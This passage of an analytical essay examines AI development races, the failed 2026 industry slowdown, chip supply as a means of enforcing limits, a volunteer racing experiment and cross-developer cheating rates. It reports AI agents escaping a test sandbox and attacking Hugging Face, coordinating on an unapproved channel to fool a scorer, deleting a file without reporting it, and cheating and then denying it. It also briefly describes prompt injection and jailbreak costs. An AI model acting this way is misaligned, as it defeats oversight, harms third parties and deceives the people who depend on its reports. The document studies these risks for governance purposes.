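Gan didn't measure the strength of the contest. He assumed the racing labs' 50% share, then derived the 7.5 points the contest must contribute to produce it. The contest's share of the extra risk also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the labs already count the harm to others closes only 39%. The average is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. The contest accounts for a large part of the hurry in both cases, but for more than half only when the danger is very high.

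Each additional lab makes the others less willing to wait. If the same total danger is divided among all the labs, the required reduction rises from 5.0 points with two labs to 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four.

A lab that slows down alone achieves little. If one of the three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06% of compute, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is 27% as large as the one from applying the same rule to all three labs.

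### The attempted slowdown of 2026

In July 2026, employees of several leading labs described this problem in a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the employees asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

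In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He argued for acting now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Anthropic could admit evaluators on its own, but it needed its competitors' agreement to set shared standards and limits.

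Competitors that agree to improve their products more slowly may break antitrust law. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) raised this problem in June, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated and verified pause. Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the general proposal.

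*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes what followed Amodei's essay. Two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company wouldn't wait for an exemption. The next day, its policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down. The complaint contains no leaked documents. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer, the public replies as acceptance, and the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies understood the legal risk.

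The plaintiffs don't object to a company that decides by itself to slow down. If courts accept that distinction, a developer could lawfully use its lead to slow down, but rivals might not be free to agree to slow down together. New chips that shrink the lead would then leave only the disputed option of an agreement. But the lawsuit contains only allegations, and Gan points out that US Department of Justice guidance weighs the benefits and harms of qualifying joint ventures and safety standards instead of banning them outright.

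The waiver had little political support. According to Huamani, Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant such companies an exemption, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Even with an American waiver, the same talks might still break European law.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. But the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit the pace of development, so Gan's model predicts that it won't slow the race. Even if audits led every lab to raise safety research from 5% of its compute to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%, because the labs would race faster.

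An agreement can leave out major companies. Three of the five largest chip designers, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, did not sign this one, and neither did the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z AI.

Each new frontier developer is another company that has to agree to slow down and that the others have to check. If every company had a 90% chance of keeping its word, independently of the rest, three companies would all do so 73% of the time and six would do so 53% of the time. In practice their decisions are linked, because a company that sees a rival break the agreement has more reason to break it too.

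Legislation could bind companies that won't slow down voluntarily. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. But an American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. If American companies alone delayed for a year, they could lose their lead, which averages seven months. This helps explain why Amodei wants both talks with China and continued controls on chip exports.

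### The case against relying on one leader

In Gan's model, a lone lab that judges the danger correctly would go as slowly as three labs under a common rule, since it has no rival to beat. But rearranging Gan's condition shows that a lone lab that underestimated the danger 33-fold would go as fast as three well-informed labs racing one another. In the main scenario, it would have to believe that full speed carried a 4% chance of catastrophe when the true figure was 75%. That belief would not be strange, given that AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10% in surveys Gan cites, although those estimates are not for this scenario.

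The lone lab also counts only its own losses from a catastrophe, which would hurt many people with no stake in the company. Even a well-informed leader might therefore go faster than the public would want.

Leaders also have an interest in when the race slows. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself. A slowdown that kept every developer in its current place would suit whoever was first. Amodei acknowledges a different conflict, which is that a leading company can more easily push others towards better safety practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission, though the head of a company is not a neutral judge of that.

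Concentrated power would be dangerous even if the technology worked perfectly. In an essay covered by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei listed AI companies among the risks because they control large data centres, have the most expertise and can influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. Capable rivals would make it harder for a developer to use those advantages against everyone else. A developer that can buy chips elsewhere is also less exposed to a supplier that raises prices or favours its own lab.

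Spreading knowledge could slow the race, even though spreading chips may speed it up. Gan considers an extreme form of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research adds to a danger that it fully shares, so they all slow to the pace of the common rule. Spreading chips doesn't have this effect, because a developer can keep what it discovers with them secret. Real publication falls well short of this ideal, since labs release findings late, withhold some, and can't keep the rest from foreign rivals.

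### Chip supply as a way to enforce limits

A government could enforce a limit on AI development by ordering suppliers to withhold chips from any developer that broke it. The penalty depends on how many suppliers take part. Suppose a developer and its rivals would each quadruple their compute in a year. If the developer has only one supplier and that supplier stops deliveries, the developer ends the year 12 months behind its rivals. If the supplier that stops would have provided only a third of the developer's new chips, the developer still triples its compute and ends the year 2.5 months behind, or not behind at all if other suppliers make up the difference.

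Having more chip designers doesn't necessarily increase the number of companies that have to cooperate, because the designs depend on the same factories. A limit enforced at the firm that does most of the advanced packaging could affect Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together, although Huawei might escape it. Wider supply would weaken enforcement much more if it came with new factories that other governments control.

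Cloud companies are another point of control. They can switch off rented chips immediately, while a halt in deliveries takes months to have much effect. A shutoff would strongly affect OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute, but would have little effect on Google or SpaceXAI, which own most of theirs. Chip sales, such as OpenAI's planned purchase of TPUs, therefore weaken this control more than new rental deals do.

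The same control is open to abuse. Google could withhold TPUs from Anthropic because Anthropic had broken a safety limit or because Gemini was falling behind, and an outsider might not be able to tell which. A public authority with published rules would make that abuse harder, but it also has opponents. David Sacks, a critic of Amodei's proposals, argued that an approval agency would leave models waiting in long queues and handicap the United States against China (reported in Fortune, 2026).

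### What each side has to assume

People who want to keep advanced chips in few hands have to assume that the leader would use a long lead to slow down, and that it roughly understands the danger. They also need some outside body that could stop the leader from using its position for other purposes. Events in 2026 don't test the first assumption. Anthropic was only narrowly ahead when it asked for a joint slowdown, so the request doesn't show what it would do with a year's lead.

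People who welcome wider chip supply can accept that it shortens the lead if they think the leader would have hurried anyway or the danger is too small to justify a delay. If they think a delay is necessary, they have to rely on rivals to agree to one or governments to impose one. An agreement would need enough openness for developers to check one another, and a government would need control over factories or clouds that serve every serious competitor, including those in China.

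## Checking the models against how developers and people behave

Race models assume that competitors take less care when their rivals are close or numerous. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested part of that assumption by paying volunteers to race each other. The evidence about real developers is patchier and consists of a few reported decisions, the wording of safety policies, and tests of released models.

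### A race between volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and analysed the choices of 338. Each person played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved the player one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved the player 1.5 steps. Players could see each other's past choices and positions. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds.

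Players earned tokens worth two pence each. If both chose Safe, each got 1 token for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end received another 100 tokens, and players who tied received 50 each. But winners, unlike losers, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

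The table shows what a player could expect to earn in a race of average length, and how often real players chose Unsafe after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 tokens | 61 | 109 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 56.4% |

Choosing Unsafe once was very tempting. Against a rival who always chose Safe, it turned a tie into a win, and in a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 60%, it carried only a 7% risk.

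Before collecting data, the researchers publicly registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a player's taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, to predict Unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. The difference between the 60% and 90% groups was less than a thirtieth of a standard deviation.

The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing how the first players behaved. Players in this group chose Unsafe more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. But 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference in Unsafe choices is not statistically significant in the regressions that control for nationality, age and sex and account for the links between players in the same pair.

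The lack of difference between 60% and 90% also conflicts with predictions based on Nash equilibrium. When Fernández Domingos and Han reduced the game to four simple strategies, both players in equilibrium chose Unsafe almost throughout at 60% and Safe throughout at 90%. At 90%, a player who stays half a step behind an Unsafe rival earns about 17 tokens without any risk, while one who matches the rival from the start can expect only 7. Real players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. They were much less sensitive to the danger than the equilibrium predicts, which weakens the earlier suggestion that developers' fear of disaster could matter more than any chip delivery.

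### Following a rival and falling behind

The researchers looked for other patterns after their predictions failed, so these findings are exploratory and need a new experiment to confirm them. The next table shows how much each factor multiplied the odds of an Unsafe choice in three versions of the analysis. Each figure applies when the players' other most recent choices were Safe. An asterisk marks results that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time.

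| Factor | Main regression | Also using the player's first choice | Allowing for differences between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's last choice was Unsafe | 1.90* | 1.83* | 1.33 |
| Each step ahead of the rival | 0.79 | 0.74* | 0.75 |
| Player's own last choice was Unsafe | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.54* |

Players' odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.9 times as high after a rival had done so, which would raise a 50% chance to 66%. But some pairs may contain two bold players, who would appear to follow each other even if neither paid attention to the other. When the analysis allows for such pairs, the odds ratio falls to 1.33 and is just short of statistical significance.

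The effect of falling behind, which the paper's title refers to, is even less certain. After two Safe choices, each step of a lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was significant in only one of the three versions. After two Unsafe choices, the estimated effect reversed, and each step of a lead raised the odds by about 23%. In a simpler regression, which assumes a lead has the same effect whatever the players last did, players who were ahead also chose Unsafe slightly more often. That may be because bold players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, which would hide any tendency for a lead to make players more cautious.

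Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players copy strategies that earn more. It reproduces the broad pattern across the three groups, but it fits best when earnings barely affect what players copy. At that setting, a player comparing two strategies whose earnings differ by 10 tokens adopts the higher-earning one 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% under random copying. The model therefore adds little support for a competitive explanation.

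### What this suggests about trailing developers

The lead rule from the Armstrong model concerns only the leader's care, but the experiment points to the teams that have fallen behind.

The lead rule and the experiment can give different predictions for the same chips, and an analyst who looks only at the leader would miss how its rivals might react. In the running example, if OpenAI gains 50% more compute, the lead rule predicts that it will take more care. But its four rivals fall another 3.5 months behind, and they will be less careful if they react like the players who had fallen behind in the experiment. If SpaceXAI gains the compute instead, the lead rule predicts no change, while the experiment suggests that SpaceXAI might take more care because it has caught up a little.

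However, few players can have fallen hopelessly behind. An Unsafe choice gained half a step on a Safe rival, so a player one step behind could draw level in two rounds. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model predicts that competitors who know they are far behind will stop cutting corners, but such short races are a poor test of that prediction. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Players had two minutes to make each decision and were competing for a prize of £2.

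The tendency to copy a rival has somewhat better support than the effect of falling behind, and copying could also spread caution. But players saw exactly what their rivals had chosen. A developer can see when a rival launches a model, but not how many tests the rival skipped, so it might mistake a well-tested launch for a rushed one.

Every player had one rival, so the experiment can't show whether more competitors lead to less safety.

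### Decisions to hurry and decisions to wait

Many experts believe that competition is dangerous. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest severity, at 3.49 out of 5, and the experts gave them a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. The description they rated already stated that racing makes unsafe releases more likely, so the ratings measure how much experts fear this effect and are not evidence that it happens.

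The most direct evidence of shortened testing concerns OpenAI. In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that staff and testing groups had only days to evaluate the company's latest models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). GPT-4 had received six months of testing, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

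This fits the lead rule, because OpenAI had few close rivals when it released GPT-4 in March 2023 and several by 2025. But OpenAI was also releasing models more often by then, and automated tests or experience with similar models could have made some checks faster. Neither explains why testers complained that the work had become less thorough and had fewer resources. Competition is therefore a likely cause, though the evidence comes from anonymous insiders.

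In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI called off the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Google released Gemini 4 Argon the next day, and OpenAI didn't release its next Astra model until mid-November, so it accepted a delay of several weeks in a close race.

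That is evidence against the simplest version of the racing argument, in which a close rival always leads a developer to ignore bad test results. But customers might have disliked a dishonest model anyway, so OpenAI's decision may have been less of a sacrifice than it appears.

OpenAI was also under scrutiny after its agents escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test in July and attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had paused some training in response to the accident. The accident explains this pause better than any change in OpenAI's lead does.

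Despite the pause, OpenAI was rolling out GPT-6 Astra by early September, the first model it had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own rules. A company can slow its training and still release a dangerous model, so analysts should record the two decisions separately.

Governments have also delayed releases. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with customer-by-customer approval, because of security concerns (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). OpenAI first gave the model to trusted partners so that the government could assess it, then released it to the public on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities.

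SpaceXAI and Meta also released models around that time. A government review had partly determined OpenAI's date, so the three releases could have fallen close together even if the companies weren't rushing to answer one another. Release dates alone are therefore weak evidence of racing.

Companies facing competition sometimes add safeguards to a potentially dangerous model without delaying its launch. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

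Counting these cases would not settle the question, because most launches produce no public reports of rushed tests or delays. The public tends to hear about rushed tests from unhappy staff, and about delays from companies that want credit for them.

### Safety policies that refer to rivals

Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Most such measures are voluntary, so a company can usually rewrite them if competition makes them burdensome.

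Some developers have said in advance that rivals' behaviour could lead them to change their rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

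The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards, since its models would add little to the existing danger. Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate.

Clauses like these make the number of competitors matter in a way it doesn't under the lead rule. A single developer with a dangerous model and poor safeguards is enough to trigger them, even if it isn't in the lead. If alternative chips helped a careless entrant build such a model, more careful developers could then relax their own rules.

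A company could want such a clause for reasons other than racing. If a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere, withholding it protects fewer people, and strict safeguards still inconvenience legitimate users. The clause also only permits a company to lower its safeguards. Stronger evidence of racing would be a company announcing that it had lowered a safeguard because a named rival lacked it.

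Anthropic more recently changed the commitment in its original 2023 policy to pause training or delay release if it could not meet its own safety requirements. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges the company to reverse the "walk-back on pause commitments" in version 3.0. Competition could explain the change, because a company that pauses falls further behind if its rivals keep going. But Anthropic may also have found its thresholds hard to apply, and the institute separately asks it to replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk.

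OpenAI's leaders can put a launch first more directly by overriding the company's Safety Advisory Group. They could do this under competitive pressure without relying on a clause about rivals. The institute recommends removing this power.

### Cheating rates across developers

Comparing released models avoids relying on what companies choose to disclose. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of *reward hacking*, which is when an AI agent finds a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the job properly. In one example Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

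The test covers 25 scenarios and 20 models. The table combines its results with each developer's position on the Artificial Analysis index in November.

| Developer | Capability rank | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | First | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1%; Claude Opus 5.5: 4.1%; Claude Opus 5: 14.1% |
| OpenAI | Second | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8%; GPT-6.2 Sol: 1.1% |
| Google | Third | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 4 Hydrogen: 18.6%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
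| SpaceXAI | More than 20 points behind | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

Four open-weight models, which generally come from developers further behind, scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. The seven models that cheated least all came from the two leading companies. These results seem to support the idea that trailing developers take less care.

Rank can't be the whole explanation, because models from the same developer cheated at very different rates. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon, a bigger ratio than the one between Grok 4.7 and Neon. Anthropic's Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. Developers may train their newest or most expensive models more carefully, and a more capable model may cheat less because it can do more of the tasks honestly.

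Google's rank also rose sharply during the autumn. To test the effect of falling behind, an analyst would need to know Google's position when it made decisions about each model, possibly months before the release.

Some of the smaller differences may be noise. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, almost reaching Neon's 8.0%, so the test can't reliably separate Anthropic's best models from Google's. The gap between those models and Grok 4.7 is much too large to dismiss as noise.

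A model with a low rate on this test may still cheat. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most also denied it when asked.

The ranking also depends on the type of danger. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. But FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found results closer to those of the cheating test. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to make four models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no general method that worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than about $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could be broken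 for far less, with costs differing more than a hundredfold.

Gray Swan also has ties to the industry. It sells private evaluations to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. FAR.AI separately found that OpenAI's model had strong safeguards, which makes favouritism a less likely explanation for the broad pattern, though FAR.AI tested a different kind of safety.

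### When care helps a company compete

The leading companies may have safer models *because* safety helps them lead. A business is unlikely to keep paying for an agent that deletes its files and hides the mistake. If customers prefer reliable agents, a careful developer earns more revenue and can buy more chips. This would produce the same ranking even if competition didn't affect how careful developers are. Tsoy's model of AI buyers predicts that developers are rewarded in this way for preventing visible mistakes.

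Public test results could strengthen that reward by letting customers compare models before buying. The connection to catastrophic risk is less direct. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that everyday cheating is a warning about more serious situations. Faisal notes Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in worse ways. If that is generally true, customers who punish everyday cheating also reduce some of the larger danger. But they would still have little reason to reward protection against, say, a biological attack on people who never bought the product.

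An analyst could use sales data to test whether customers behave this way, by checking whether developers gain business after their models' cheating rates fall, while allowing for changes in price and capability. Insurance prices could provide similar evidence if insurers charged less to cover agents that did better on independent tests. Government reviews already affect release dates directly, as OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2026, but they reward safety only if better-tested models get through sooner.

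### Isolating the effect of chip supply

Fernández Domingos and Han kept the competitive structure of their race the same in every group, and Gray Swan compares finished models without recording how much compute their developers had. Neither design can isolate the effect of a change in chip supply. Isolating it requires following the same developers before and after some of them receive chips.

The outcome should be something a developer controls, such as the number of days between finishing a model and releasing it, the share of compute it uses for safety, or how often its executives overrule a failed test. Cheating rates are less suitable because they also depend on the model's abilities. Epoch AI already estimates how much compute each developer uses, but companies rarely publish the safety figures.

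SpaceX's rental of Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May 2026 moved compute from one competitor to another, but it would be hard to use as a natural experiment. If testing times for both companies' models were public, an analyst could compare them before and after the deal, using OpenAI and Google to allow for industry-wide trends. However, the US government restricted Anthropic's new models soon after the deal, and the attack on Hugging Face followed in July. Either event could have changed testing times by itself. The companies also chose to make the deal, and SpaceX might have been planning to change how it developed models anyway.

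Unexpected delivery delays would make a cleaner test. Suppose two developers have ordered similar numbers of TPUs, and a fault at a packaging plant holds up one order for four months. The fault has nothing to do with either company's attitude to safety, so a later difference in their testing would be better evidence that chip supply affects testing. An analyst would also have to check the other developers, because the delay changes how far ahead or behind they are. One such delay would not be enough, because if five developers each release four major models a year, there are only 20 launches to compare, and many of those are responses to the same news.

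Researchers could study the mechanism sooner by running another volunteer race. Halfway through, they could give some players a faster engine, choosing at random whether it went to the leader, the player behind or both. They could also vary the number of rivals from one to four. The original experiment paid each person at most £7, so a larger one would be affordable. The new experiment would show whether people become less careful when a rival gains speed, but not whether a company with lawyers, customers and billions of dollars at stake would do the same.
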